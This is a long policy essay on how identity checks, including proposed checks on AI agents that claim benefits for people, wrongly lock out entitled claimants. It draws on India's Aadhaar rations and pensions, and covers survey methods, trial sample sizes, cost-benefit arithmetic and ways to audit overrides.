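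The main argument for the proposal is that people shouldn't have to find their way through apps and portals. They could instead speak to an agent, which would find services, prove their eligibility and complete the transaction. Ramesh Raskar, an MIT professor who promotes the idea, uses the example of a 70-year-old woman in rural Bihar whose agent plans her trip to the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. He also argues that giving everyone an agent would decentralise AI, and that India has already built the hard part in its identity and payment systems.

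*AI Agents for Kumbh Mela* (Dhavse, Gedam and colleagues, 2026), a related whitepaper that Raskar co-wrote, addresses some of the obvious objections. It proposes a voice agent for the 2027 pilgrimage at Nashik that would work in more than 20 Indian languages, on basic phones, automated phone lines and kiosks as well as smartphones. The agent would add to existing infrastructure without replacing it. It would help people like Bonjh Hembrom, who has no phone, far more than a smartphone app would.

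An AI agent wouldn't repair a claimant's Aadhaar record. If it used Aadhaar to prove the claimant's identity, it would probably inherit any errors in the record, such as a misspelt name or a dead phone number. Biometric Update says more generally that agents inherit the fragmentation of the services they rely on.

The pilgrimage is also an easy test. A hotel that turns a pilgrim's agent away loses a booking, and the pilgrim can try another hotel, so two of the five premises do not hold here. Dhavse and colleagues plan to run their 10,000-person pilot across colleges in Nashik. If most participants are students, a good result will be weak evidence of how 80-year-olds would fare when applying for pensions.

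Anuradha Sajjanhar, who teaches politics and policy at the University of East Anglia, argues in *AI Agents and the Next Layer of India’s Digital Infrastructure* (2026) that Doot would distribute "mediated access, not infrastructural authority". Everyone would get an agent, but the state and the designers would still control the identity records, data standards and objectives that determine what the agent can do. She also worries that language models make things up and, when acting for a person, would act on what they made up. It isn't clear to her how anyone would notice or contest such an error.

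Her first point fits the ration record closely. Santoshi's family had Aadhaar numbers but no power over the office that should have linked the numbers. Her point about invention is weaker than when she made it, given how well the best models now do. Doot's confirmation step would also catch some mistakes, but not many for a person who can't check what she is confirming. Jane Smith's phone number is a small example of the problem.

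Sajjanhar also defends friction itself, arguing that people contest decisions by negotiating and disagreeing. This is hard to accept when a labourer loses a day's wages to correct a spelling, but more convincing for a dealer who could once be persuaded to let a neighbour collect an old man's rice.

### When the other routes close

Ayan Pahwa, an engineer who builds agents, proposes in a reader's contribution to ThePrint, *India’s AI Mission Is Underfunding the Layer Citizens Actually Touch* (2026), that when biometrics fail, the agent should send the person to a human route instead of silently dropping her. This is a sensible rule, but it works only if a human route exists.

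If agents work well for most people, the benefits counter could close. Suppose, with invented figures, that a counter costs $100,000 a year and handles 10,000 visits, or $10 each. If agents take over nine-tenths of the visits, the rest cost $100 each, and a manager will propose closing the counter. The people still using it would mostly be those for whom agents don't work.

The totals might look fine even if some people lose a benefit they used to get. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit and 150 go without because they can't manage the paperwork. Agents get 120 of those through, but the office then closes its counter, and 40 people who relied on it can't pass the agent's checks. Now 70 people go without, 40 of whom used to get their money. The office can still truthfully report a success, because fewer than half as many people go without as before.

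AI agents are too new for anyone to have observed this, but parts of it appeared when services moved online. Officials told Parvati Devi to go online for her ration card, and the US Social Security Administration tried to end identity checks by phone while it was closing offices.

The American agency's partial retreat shows that closure isn't inevitable, but the agency retreated only after pressure from AARP and others. Ration cardholders in Jharkhand had no lobby of that size. Their complaints helped get reconciliation suspended, but the fingerprint check stayed in place.

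Flooding could push offices the other way, towards requiring everyone to appear in person. That would protect people who can't use an agent but hurt those who can't travel, including many of the older Americans who had relied on the phone. An office that accepts only agents or only in-person visits will exclude the people who can't use that route.

### Evidence that would settle it

The inference from the ration and pension record to AI agents would be seriously weakened if a government made an agent credential compulsory for some benefit and the share of entitled people receiving that benefit held steady or rose, including among the very old and people with no smartphone. If the share rose overall but fell in those two groups, the ration pattern would have recurred, hidden by the higher average.

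It also matters whether refusals repeat. If refused agents usually get through on the next attempt, the checks are only a nuisance. But the first premise is right if the same people fail every month and they are the ones with old phone numbers and unlinked records.

If the premise about cost is right, merchants that block agents should start letting them in as they lose sales, while public offices that buy the same protection should leave it on. This prediction could soon prove wrong. If benefits offices unblock agents just as quickly, officials care more about wrongful refusals than their budgets would suggest.

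Staffing and hours at office counters are easy to monitor. If offices maintain both after most claimants have switched to agents, few people will be left with no way to claim, however badly the checks on agents work.

In India, wrongful refusals came to light mostly through reporters, activists and researchers. If a benefits agency found a group of locked-out claimants in its own records and restored their payments before anyone outside noticed, that would be good evidence that checks in front of AI agents can work differently.

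## How to measure wrongful lockout

An agency would miss most locked-out claimants if it searched only its own logs, because the log for each check covers only the people who reached that check. Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to a benefit and want to claim it through an AI agent. The agency requires two working contact channels, binds the agent to the person, runs a live check such as a code or a face scan, and then decides whether to let the agent in.

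| Step | People who reach it | Share it stops | People it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working contact channels | 100,000 | 4% | 4,000 |
| Binding the agent to the person | 96,000 | 2% | 1,920 |
| Live check | 94,080 | 1.5% | 1,411 |
| Website accepts the agent | 92,669 | 1% | 927 |

Together these steps block about 8,260 people, or 8.3% of those entitled. The team that runs the live check sees about 1,410 failures among 94,080 people, so its dashboard shows a 1.5% failure rate. That rate leaves out the nearly 6,000 people who never reach the check and the 927 who pass it but whose agents the website then refuses.

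Now suppose a phone line gets 60% of the blocked people through. About 3,300 remain locked out, which is 3.3% of everyone entitled. The dashboard then overstates the harm from the live check, because about 850 of the people who failed it get through by phone, and it understates the harm from the whole system.

A manager who trusted the dashboard would also work on the live check first, but a perfect live check would unblock about 1,400 people, while halving the number who lack a second channel would unblock about 1,900. The phone line's 60% rescue rate also needs checking. If staff finish each case by emailing a link, they may rescue none of the 4,000 people with only one channel. In that case, even if they still rescue 60% of the others, about 5,700 people stay locked out instead of 3,300.

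The 4% in the first row may be too low. *State of Aadhaar* (Totapally, Sonderegger and colleagues, 2019) found that only 39% of adults in India with Aadhaar had a correct mobile number linked to it in 2019. Another 15% had a wrong number on record, 39% had never given one, and the rest didn't know. An agent service that sent its codes to the linked numbers would have stopped more than half of these adults at the first step. The share with a correct number has probably risen since.

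### How two Indian surveys counted

Household surveys also reach people who never got to a scanner, whom logs miss. Between November 2017 and February 2018, the research firm IDinsight surveyed 2,947 rural households in three Indian states, according to Omidyar Network (2018), the philanthropic investor that paid for the work. The share of ration users who went without rations for an Aadhaar-related reason was 0.8% in Andhra Pradesh, 2.2% in Rajasthan and 0.8% in West Bengal. The Week's *Aadhaar leads to exclusion, denial of benefits* (2018) puts the total at about 2 million people a month.

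Exclusion from rations for any reason was 9.9% a month in Rajasthan and 1.1% in Andhra Pradesh. Aadhaar accounted for about a fifth of the exclusion in Rajasthan and nearly three-quarters of it in Andhra Pradesh, where the ration shops otherwise worked well.

Srivastava (2018) reported that failed authentication accounted for 1.2 points of the 2.2% excluded because of Aadhaar in Rajasthan. The rest presumably came from problems such as a missing or mistyped link between the Aadhaar number and the ration card. A perfect count of people whose authentication failed would therefore have included about half of that 2.2%, and an eighth of everyone who went without rations.

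The state figures are based on few households. If IDinsight split its sample evenly, 0.8% is about eight households in a state and 2.2% is about 22. The margin of error would then put Rajasthan's rate between about 1.3% and 3.1%, and the true range is wider because households in the same village share the same shop.

Accounts of the survey also differ about the period it covered. Omidyar Network describes monthly exclusion, whereas the Center for Global Development describes people who went without in one of the previous three months. If 2.2% is the share who missed at least one month in three, and each of them missed only one, the monthly rate is a third of that, or about 700,000 people a month rather than 2 million.

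In 2019, the consultancy Dalberg ran two larger surveys with money from Omidyar Network's Indian arm, which also funds digital identity work. Dalberg's methodology note, *State of Aadhaar 2019* (2019), describes both. The shorter survey took ten minutes and covered 147,868 households in an existing national panel. The longer one took 45 minutes and covered 19,209 adults in 16 states and Delhi. Most of the findings on exclusion come from the longer survey.

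Dalberg's headline finding is that 0.8% of people had lost a welfare service because of Aadhaar, and 3.3% (3.5% in the body of the same publication) had lost one for other reasons. The services were food rations, social pensions and the rural jobs programme, which guarantees paid manual work. Dalberg counted a person as excluded if she had no ration card, job card or pension, or if officials had cancelled it. If she had a valid card but went home without grain, Dalberg counted this separately, as a denial. A family with a valid card could therefore go without its rice for half a year and not be included in the 0.8%.

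The percentage depends on what Dalberg included. Adding people who had never managed to get one of the three services raises it from 0.8% to 2.5%, and adding phone and bank accounts raises it to 6.1%. People judged their own eligibility, and nobody checked it.

To measure denials, interviewers asked ration users about their last attempt to collect grain. The fingerprint check had failed for 4.7% of users: 3.2% got their grain anyway and 1.5% didn't. A table in Dalberg's methodology note lists 4.7% as the rate of "denial" of rations, apparently because it includes people who failed the check but still got their grain. Using that figure would overstate the number who went without by a factor of about three.

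### What people can't report

Interviewers also relied on people to know why they had gone without. Among pensioners, 19% hadn't received their pension when they last expected it. Only 0.5% of all pensioners blamed Aadhaar and 5.7% gave another reason, which leaves about 13% who didn't know why. The share who lost a payment because of Aadhaar could therefore be anywhere from 0.5%, the figure usually quoted, to about 13%.

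Some pensioners may not know they have been paid because the money goes to bank accounts they have forgotten. Among people who received direct transfers from the government, 9% reported that a payment had gone to the wrong account.

The answers a survey offers also affect how much lockout it finds. The shorter survey counted two answers as Aadhaar-related, that the person was eligible but couldn't link Aadhaar to the service and that the fingerprint or iris scan hadn't worked. A man whose application failed because two offices spelt his name differently might choose neither. Dalberg's two surveys also differed on the simpler question of how many Aadhaar cards contain errors. The shorter one found errors on 4% of cards and the longer one on 10.4%, which Dalberg puts down to differences in phrasing, sample size and weighting.

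Asking people whether anyone has denied them a service can also miss lockouts, because people don't always see them as denials. Prashant, a driver in Bangalore, told Dalberg's interviewers that he had missed two months of rations while waiting for someone to link his card, and that every four or five months a fingerprint problem delayed his ration or made him miss it for the month. He didn't think it was worth complaining about. Others who had gone without a service for months didn't call it denial, as long as the service resumed. Among people who had lost a service because of Aadhaar, 67% said they were satisfied with Aadhaar. Interviewers would do better to ask what a household collected in March and April, and classify the answers afterwards.

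### Why the Jharkhand figure is different

| What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Rural ration users in Rajasthan who went without for an Aadhaar-related reason, 2017–18 | 2.2% |
| People across India who lost a welfare service because of Aadhaar, 2019 | 0.8% |
| Ration users who failed the fingerprint check on their last visit and got no grain, 2019 | 1.5% |
| Extra households that got nothing in a month because of the check, Jharkhand trial, 2017 | 2.4 points |

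The Jharkhand trial didn't rely on people to name a cause, so its 2.4-point estimate includes those who blamed the dealer or didn't know what had gone wrong. The estimate also subtracts people who gained from the check, whereas a survey counts only those who lost.

Asking people why they went without grain would have missed most of the harm when Jharkhand cut its shipments to shops in July 2017. Customers who found the shop empty would have said there was no grain, and the interviewer would have recorded a reason unrelated to Aadhaar. Self-reports also include authentication failures that never happened, because customers will report a failed scan if their dealer falsely told them it failed.

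The trial and the 2019 survey also covered different places and dates. The trial measured the first months of a compulsory check, in areas where 23% of households had no linked number. The survey covered states with very different rules. In Assam, 90% of residents had no Aadhaar, yet only 1.7% of people reported losing or failing to get any of the five services because of Aadhaar. Services there presumably didn't require it. The same figure was 21% in Punjab and 5.9% in Jharkhand, which was just under the national average. Dalberg didn't explain the variation between states, and says its results aren't comparable with the 2017–18 survey.

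### What the Aadhaar authority doesn't record

India's identity authority has handled more than 170 billion authentications, but it can't say how many were for food. It keeps no record of what each one was for, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026), a statement a minister gave to parliament in March. Section 32 of Parliament of India's *Aadhaar (Targeted Delivery of Financial and Other Subsidies, Benefits and Services) Act* (2016) bars the authority from collecting or keeping any information about the purpose of an authentication. This protects people, since a central list of every hospital, bank and ration shop that had checked someone's identity would be a detailed record of their life.

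The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021) reports that the authority had not analysed why authentications failed in particular states because, it told the auditors, it received no location data. The authority said that 74–76% of fingerprint transactions succeeded in 2019–20, up from 70–72% three years earlier, but it didn't show the auditors how it had arrived at those figures.

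Even a reliable failure rate per scan would be a poor measure of how many people went without rations, because most people scan again after a failure. The auditor cited government estimates that 37% of authentications failed in Rajasthan in 2016–17 and 49% in Jharkhand. In the survey a year later, 2.2% of Rajasthan's ration users had gone without because of Aadhaar. In 2019, 27% of people who used a fingerprint check failed on the first try, and they needed 1.4 tries on average.

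Counting ration cards instead of scans gets closer to measuring wrongful lockout. Singh and Chhatre (2019), in *Aadhar Authentication Failure in Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*, found that 94,030 ration cards, or 2.5%, failed authentication in the state in December 2017. That is three times the share of people who told IDinsight's interviewers that they had gone without rations because of Aadhaar. Of the 94,030 cards, 5,264 had also failed in November. If failures were random and November's rate was similar, only about 2,350 would have failed in both months, so some households do fail repeatedly. But a card that failed in November and not in December may have passed, or its owners may have stopped going to the shop.

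The body that requests a check knows its purpose, so it can help measure wrongful lockout despite the missing purpose field. A state food department, for example, could count the cardholders whose scans failed and who bought no grain that month by any route, and publish that number without reporting anything to the identity authority.

Complaints are a poor substitute for such a count. Among people who had trouble enrolling in Aadhaar or updating their details, 4% made a formal complaint. Only 13% had heard of the helplines and 1% had used them. The auditor also found that the complaints were too badly organised to analyse clearly.

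### Counting the people an agent check locks out

No service that checks AI agents appears to have published a measure of how many entitled people it locks out. The method below adapts the one used in the ration studies to AI agents.

The agency should set the list of entitled people before the check begins, and take it from a source that the check can't alter. For Ruth's housing benefit, that could be everyone who received it last year and whose income still qualifies. The agency then follows those people for a year, whatever happens to their accounts. If staff delete the account of someone who can't pass the check, she stays in the denominator and counts as locked out. A list of last year's recipients still omits people who qualified but never got the benefit, so the agency also needs a household survey or income records to find them.

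Next, it should interview people who dropped out. In the opening example, the agency would compare its list with its payment records and find about 8,260 people who hadn't completed a claim through an agent. It doesn't know how many of them got the benefit by phone. If it interviews a random 400 of them and 40% still don't have the benefit, it can estimate that 3,300 people are locked out, give or take 400. If it instead interviewed a random 400 of all 100,000 people, it would find only about 13 who were locked out, and its estimate would range from about 1,600 to 5,000.

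Interviewers should contact these people by letter or in person, since many are on the list because their phone number or email no longer works. They should first ask whether, when and how the person got the benefit, and only then what went wrong. People who don't reply make the result less certain. If 300 of the 400 reply and 120 of them are locked out, the true share could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 100 are locked out, to 55%, if all of them are.

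Surveying people who help others with identity checks is cheaper. For *Aadhaar Card Please…*, Venugopal (2023) surveyed 433 people who run rural digital centres in India and help their neighbours with Aadhaar. Nearly 60% listed fingerprint mismatch as a problem their clients had, 52% listed codes that came late or never, and 20% listed several people sharing one mobile number. These percentages count helpers who reported a problem, so they don't show how many clients had it, and Venugopal warns that the sample doesn't represent the population. For AI agents, librarians and welfare advisers could similarly tell researchers which failures to ask about.

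### A randomised start and its sample size

Interviews can't show how many people would have gone without anyway. To estimate that, the agency should introduce the check in random order, as Jharkhand did with its fingerprint machines, and compare people who face it with people who don't yet. A website can randomise person by person, which is more precise than randomising whole districts. The objection that this makes life harder for a randomly chosen group is weaker if the agency intends to introduce the check for everyone and can't do it all at once, because randomisation then decides only who goes first. To keep the comparison group usable, the agency also shouldn't change other rules for everyone at once, as Jharkhand did with its shipments.

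The number of people needed depends mainly on how small a change the agency wants to detect. With a 5% significance level (a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real one), each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the lockout rate without the check and p₂ is the rate with it. To detect a rise from 2% to 3%:

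n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

So the trial needs about 3,800 people with the check and 3,800 without it.

| Rise to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,100 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 |

If the agency randomises by office instead of by person, it will need a larger sample, because people at the same office tend to have the same problems. Dalberg allowed for a similar effect in its 2019 survey by multiplying its sample by 1.5, which here would mean about 5,700 people in each group. Dalberg's 1,000 interviews per state were enough for the five-point margin of error it wanted, but not to reliably distinguish 2% from 3%.

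A bigger mistake is including people who would never use an agent. If only a tenth of claimants use one, a rise of one percentage point among them raises the overall rate by only a tenth of a point. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.1% takes about 315,000 people in each group. The agency should ask claimants beforehand whether they plan to use an agent, and randomise only those who say yes.

Payment records make a large trial cheap, because the agency already knows whom it paid. But if payments fall by one percentage point in the group with the check, some of the unpaid claimants may be impostors whom the check rightly stopped. The agency would have to verify the identities of a sample of the unpaid claimants by some method other than the check it is testing before it counted the whole drop as wrongful lockout.

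### Test users, group results and waiting times

An agency can create accounts for invented people and have staff or contractors try to claim through an agent. Because the agency knows these test users are entitled, every refusal is an error. One test user might have a phone number that changed last year, another might have a married name on one record and a maiden name on the other, and a third might use a screen reader and an agent from a small developer. The accounts have to exist in the real system, which outsiders such as Propel's testers couldn't arrange.

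Test users show which people the system refuses, and a survey can estimate how many such people there are. If the system refuses nine out of ten test users with an outdated phone number, and 5% of real claimants have one, it will refuse about 4.5% of claimants for that reason before any fallback. Designers test only the problems they have thought of, which is a good reason to interview the dropouts first.

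Results should include a breakdown by age, disability, language and phone ownership, because an average can hide differences between groups. Among Indian adults with Aadhaar, 3.6% of those with one year of schooling couldn't get a welfare service because of linking or scanning problems, compared with 1.9% of those with ten years. Among homeless people, 14% had lost or failed to get some service because of Aadhaar. Dalberg could report that figure only because it had sought out 478 homeless people. Its published list of background questions for the longer survey doesn't include disability or language, so Dalberg can't tell whether blind people or speakers of minority languages did worse.

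Each group needs a large enough sample of its own. To detect a rise from 2% to 3% among people without a smartphone, the trial needs 3,800 of them in each arm. If they make up a tenth of claimants, a random sample of claimants would need 38,000 people in each arm to include that many, so it makes sense to recruit them separately. The groups most at risk may show larger effects, which take fewer people to detect. The agency should name the groups in advance. If it tests 20 of them at the 5% level, it can expect one false alarm even when the check harms nobody.

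The agency also has to measure how long people wait. Suppose the phone line in the opening example rescues 2,000 people in a day, another 2,000 in five days and the remaining 950 in thirty. The agency can truthfully report an average resolution time of about eight days, but that average leaves out the 3,300 people it never rescued. A better measure is the share of blocked people who are still locked out after a day, a week and a month. Here, those shares are 76%, 52% and 40%. If the benefit lapses after a week, people rescued on day thirty have already lost money.

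### The privacy cost of group data

Reporting lockouts by disability or language requires knowing who is disabled and what language each person speaks. The Aadhaar Act deliberately keeps most of this out of the identity database. The database may hold a name, an address and a date of birth, but not race, religion, caste, tribe, ethnicity, language, income, medical history or records of entitlement. The authority could in principle count failures by age, but it can't count them by language or disability from its own data. Such breakdowns would also be useful to a government that wanted to single out a minority.

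The privacy risk is greater with agents because they visit so many services. If an agent's credential recorded that its owner was blind, every website it visited could read that, including sites that wanted to exploit her. A central log of refused agents, with the purpose of each visit, could show that someone had tried to reach a debt adviser and then a cancer clinic. Designs like China's, which hide a person's identity from services, prevent this, but they also prevent a service from noticing that it keeps refusing the same person.

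Most of the measurement doesn't require storing sensitive data in the system itself. An agency running a trial with two groups of 3,800 people can ask the 7,600 volunteers, with their consent, about disability, language and phones, and keep the answers apart from the login records. It then holds sensitive facts about 7,600 people instead of 100,000. A service can count refusals by day and type of check without recording names.

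These precautions make wrongful lockout harder to measure. In a village with two blind pensioners, a table of refusals by village and disability would reveal who they were, so the agency has to merge or leave out small groups, which may be the ones that fare worst. People who volunteer for a survey also differ from those who don't. In the 2017–18 survey, more than 96% of respondents thought it important to know what the government would do with their Aadhaar data, and people who distrust what they are told about this are likely to decline to take part. If they are also more likely to be locked out, a lockout survey will understate the problem.

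Testing with invented claimants doesn't expose real claimants' private data, so an agency that can't justify collecting data on disability can still send test users with screen readers through its checks every month and publish how many of them got the benefit.

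## How to limit wrongful lockout

An agency that has measured how many entitled people its check stops may conclude that the check isn't worth having. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) suggests finding out what kind of fraud a scheme has before choosing a check, because an identity check can't stop a dealer from giving people less than the full weight or correct a survey that wrongly classes a well-off family as poor.

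The need for an identity check also depends on whether one person's use of a service takes it away from another. A sack of rice feeds one family, but an uninvited guest at a farming clinic takes almost nothing away from the others. Even so, at least five Indian government schemes required Aadhaar for benefits like clinics and coaching classes. An AI agent that asks a benefits office for its opening hours is like the clinic guest, and it doesn't need to prove whom it works for.

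A check can work well when the fraud consists of fake accounts. Muralidharan and colleagues cite Prabhat Barnwal's study of India's cooking-gas subsidy. Household purchases of subsidised gas fell by 11–14% when the government began paying the subsidy into Aadhaar-linked bank accounts, and rose again when it withdrew the reform. The fall was concentrated among the largest buyers, which suggests that most of that gas had been going to the black market. But Barnwal had no household survey to match against the sales records, so some families may have lost their gas too.

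### Fraud prevented and harm done

A check is worth having if

impostors stopped × loss each would have caused

is greater than

entitled people wrongly stopped × harm to each + cost of running the check

Suppose Ruth's benefits office is deciding whether to require a face scan, on top of the usual login, when an agent tries to read a benefit balance or change the bank account that receives the payments. Suppose also that the scan costs nothing and stops 80% of impostors and 2% of genuine claimants. The figures are invented.

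| | Reading a balance | Changing a bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a year | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Requests from impostors | 20 | 100 |
| Impostors the scan stops | 16 | 80 |
| Loss each would have caused | $50 | $3,000 |
| Fraud prevented | $800 | $240,000 |
| Genuine requests wrongly stopped | 2,000 | 198 |
| Harm from each wrongful stop | $10 | $1,000 |
| Harm done | $20,000 | $198,000 |

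For checking a balance, the scan does 25 times as much harm as it prevents, even though each wrongful stop leads only to a phone call. The scan would break even only if a stranger seeing Ruth's balance cost her $1,250. The ordinary login and a read-only permission are enough for this task.

For the bank account, the scan's estimated benefit exceeds its harm by $42,000, a narrow margin given that the inputs are guesses. If a missed payment does $1,250 of harm instead of $1,000, the scan does more harm than good. The higher figure is quite possible, because people who can't move their payments out of a closed account may miss their rent.

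Adding a counter where staff check documents, at $50 a case, gets 90% of the wrongly stopped claimants through, but a tenth of the impostors fool the staff. The office then prevents $216,000 of fraud instead of $240,000, while the harm to genuine claimants falls to about $20,000. After the counter's $13,900 cost, the net gain rises from $42,000 to about $182,000. So for the high-risk action, the office should keep the scan and focus on improving the alternative for people it wrongly stops.

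A total in dollars doesn't show who bears the losses. When a thief redirects a claimant's payments, the victim is also a claimant, so theft and wrongful lockout harm much the same people. But when a dealer steals grain, the state loses money, while a wrongful refusal leaves a poor family without food. An agency comparing those two harms should say openly how many rupees of theft it would accept to avoid one missed ration.

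### Andhra Pradesh's smartcards

*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) provides the best evidence that a tighter check needn't hurt the people it serves. The study, done with the government of Andhra Pradesh in southern India, covered social pensions and the rural jobs programme, which guarantees each household 100 days of paid work a year.

Under the old system, workers collected their wages at a post office. Many, especially those who couldn't read, left their papers with the local official who recorded their work, and he withdrew the cash for the whole village. If a worker had earned 100 rupees, the official could report 150, hand over 90 and keep 60. He could also claim wages for a real person who had done no work and received no money.

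The new system gave each person a bank account and a card with a chip that typically stored their fingerprints. A payment agent in the village put the card into a small machine, which chose one of the ten fingers at random to scan, compared the print with the one on the chip and printed a receipt. Some machines announced the amount in Telugu, the local language. Banks ran the scheme through contractors, who were supposed to hire agents who were women, lived in the village and weren't related to its officials.

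The state used a lottery to decide when each of 296 sub-districts would get the cards. The first 112 got them more than two years before the last 45, and the other 139 served as a buffer in between. The researchers surveyed households in 880 villages in the first and last groups in 2010 and 2012, and matched the answers to official payment records.

| Outcome | Where cards came last | Change where cards came first |
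|---|---|---|
| Leakage of wages | 30.8% | down 12.7 points |
| Leakage of pensions | about 6% | down 2.8 points |
| Time to collect a wage payment | about 112 minutes | down 22 minutes |
| Wait between work and pay | about 34 days | down 5.8 to 10 days |
| Households that got work under the scheme | 42% | up 7.1 points |
| Pension enrolment | | no change |

The state spent no more than before, so the extra money that workers received was money officials had been stealing. The rise in households with work is surprising, since officials with less to steal might have put less effort into the scheme. The researchers' explanation is that officials could no longer bill for people who hadn't worked, so they gave those people real work.

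They also compared the whole spread of outcomes and found that households in the early areas did at least as well at every point, including the bottom. This is good evidence against widespread harm, but it doesn't prove that nobody lost, because one household can drop in the ranking while another takes its place.

The state never made the card compulsory. A village switched to the new system once 40% of its beneficiaries had enrolled, and the agent paid everyone else in cash against a paper list. Overrides were generous for people whose fingerprint checks failed. After two years, only about half of all payments used the card.

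Allowing manual payments measurably reduced the security gain. Payments got faster for everyone in the villages that switched, with or without a card, but leakage fell only among people who had one. That comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that money paid by hand went on leaking as before. The researchers had feared that if every real worker enrolled and only invented names stayed on the paper list, leakage might hardly fall until manual payments stopped. It fell by two-fifths with half the payments still manual, so the state got a large part of the possible gain without forcing anyone to pass a scan.

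In the eight study districts, the new wage system cost about $4 million a year to run. It saved workers time worth $4.5 million and cut leakage by $38.5 million. Around nine in ten people who had used the cards preferred them to the old system.

The government still nearly scrapped the scheme. Officials who had lost income couldn't complain about that, so they reported that the system was malfunctioning and inconveniencing pensioners. Ministers couldn't tell whether these reports were true until the survey results came in. In Jharkhand, officials made the opposite mistake and discounted true reports of exclusion because they thought the activists making them were simply against Aadhaar.

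For AI agents, the closest equivalent would be an agent credential that gives people faster service, while those without one keep the old route. The Andhra result is less encouraging for services where the main loss isn't identity fraud, and it comes from a test on regular cash payments, handed over in person by someone who lived nearby.

### Several ways to pass

Repeated attempts get most people through. In one survey in Rajasthan, fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries passed the Aadhaar check on the first attempt, but about 96% passed within four. The other 4% needed a different method. The Aadhaar authority now offers fingerprints, one-time codes and face scans, the solution the Ministry of Electronics & IT prefers.

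A second way to verify identity helps only people who can use it. Suppose fingerprint checks fail for 4% of people, and 30% of people have no working phone to receive a code. If the two problems are unrelated, 1.2% of people can use neither method. If 80% of the people whose fingerprints fail also have no working phone, because most of them are old and poor, 3.2% can use neither, and the phone code helps only one in five of the people it was added for.

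Local fallbacks in India still depend on phones. In October 2026 the supply department in Kushinagar, a district in Uttar Pradesh, told ration shops to send a code when an old person's fingerprint or eye scan doesn't match, according to the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran. The report covers a sub-district with 184 shops and some 85,500 ration cards. The arrangement it describes has no provision for old people without phones. Muralidharan and colleagues mention a widow in Bihar who lost her Aadhaar card and couldn't recover the number, because most ways of recovering it required a registered phone or email address.

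Every added method is also another way in for a thief, who will choose the easiest. If the face scan lets through one impostor in 1,000 and the code lets through one in 50, a service that accepts either is about as safe as the code alone. The service can limit the damage by allowing fewer actions with the weaker method. A code sent by post to Ruth's address could be enough to renew her benefit but not to change her bank account.

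To confirm identity, an agent service could offer a code by text, a code by letter, a call back from the office, and a visit to a library or post office. At least one method should work without a phone or an email account. A letter takes several days, so it is useful only if the deadline allows for the delay.

### Overrides and how to audit them

An override lets a staff member admit someone after the check has failed. In Andhra Pradesh's ration shops, village revenue officers, who work for the state and not for the shop, have this power. In a survey of 556 beneficiaries of three programmes in the state's Krishna district, 2% said they had lost rations because of a technology failure, and the researchers reported that these cases were resolved quickly. The survey is weaker evidence than the smartcard trial because Krishna is the state's richest district and the survey had no comparison group.

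Whoever hands out the goods shouldn't also control the override. Kotwal and Ramaswami (2018) note in *Aadhaar that doesn’t exclude* that a dealer can falsely claim a scan failed, and if he also controls the override, he can record a manual sale in the customer's name and keep the rice. An honest dealer will use the override only if the state replaces the grain he gives out.

It is better to let officers use the override freely and check afterwards how they used it than to cap its use to prevent abuse. If overrides were capped at 2% of sales, for example, a village of retired labourers would hit the cap in the first week, and those not yet served would go without.

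The auditor can phone or visit a random sample of people whose names appear on overrides, and ask what they received and when. If 5% of an officer's overrides are fake, checking 60 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The agency can also use the sampling rate to set the fine. If a fake override is worth 600 rupees to a dealer and the auditor checks one in 20, the fine has to be more than 12,000 rupees to make the fraud unprofitable. Muralidharan and colleagues tried a related approach in the southern state of Telangana, where they called beneficiaries to ask about their experience, and found that this monitoring significantly improved the service. They recommend thousands of short calls a day. People without phones need a visit, or the audit will miss the customers who are easiest to cheat.

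The auditor should look at officers who rarely use the override as well as those who use it often. An officer with 500 elderly pensioners and no overrides all year is probably turning people away.

For AI agents, the override is usually a helpdesk, and thieves call helpdesks too. A caller who knows Ruth's date of birth and sounds distressed can persuade a sympathetic clerk to reset her login. The office can let one clerk restore access for renewals but require a second to approve a new bank account, and it can write to Ruth's old address whenever either happens. It should also record the clerk's reason, because an auditor can't investigate an override that looks like an ordinary login.

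### Offline checks and yearly checks

The Andhra card stored the fingerprints on its chip, so the machine could compare them without a signal. But an offline machine can't check whether someone reported the card stolen that morning or, where families may choose their shop, whether the family has already collected its grain elsewhere.

The 2022 review by Muralidharan and colleagues proposes that people who are content to use one shop pass an online check once a year, to confirm that they exist, and use offline checks in between. The dealer would upload the records every month.

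Madhya Pradesh, a large state in central India, had designed something simpler some years before 2018. Kotwal and Ramaswami, who had been enthusiastic supporters of Aadhaar, describe the plan. Agencies with no connection to the ration shops would scan each household's biometrics once a year and give it coupons, bar-coded to prevent copying, to exchange for grain. The agencies would be paid by volume, so they would earn more by getting people through, and dealers would have no part in the biometric check. The state government lost its nerve just before the launch, so nobody knows how well the plan would have worked.

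Checking less often doesn't by itself reduce the amount of grain people lose. If a check wrongly refuses 2% of people and they lose whatever it controls, a monthly check costs the average person

12 × 0.02 × 1 month = 0.24 months a year

and a yearly check costs

1 × 0.02 × 12 months = 0.24 months a year

A yearly check is better than a monthly one because it leaves time to fix a failed check. Someone who fails in March, with coupons that last until May, can try an iris scan, correct her record or ask for a home visit before she misses a meal. With a monthly check, she has only until the dealer closes to do this. But if the agency running the yearly check turns her away without offering these options, she is worse off than under a monthly check, because she loses a year of coupons.

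Paying by volume would also encourage an agency to approve people who don't exist, so the state would have to inspect a sample of the households. If 5% of pensioners die each year and no family reports it, a yearly check lets payments continue for six months on average after a death, and about 2.5% of the money goes to people who have died. Linking the pension list to death registers would recover some of this money, but it could also cut off living pensioners, as false death records have done before.

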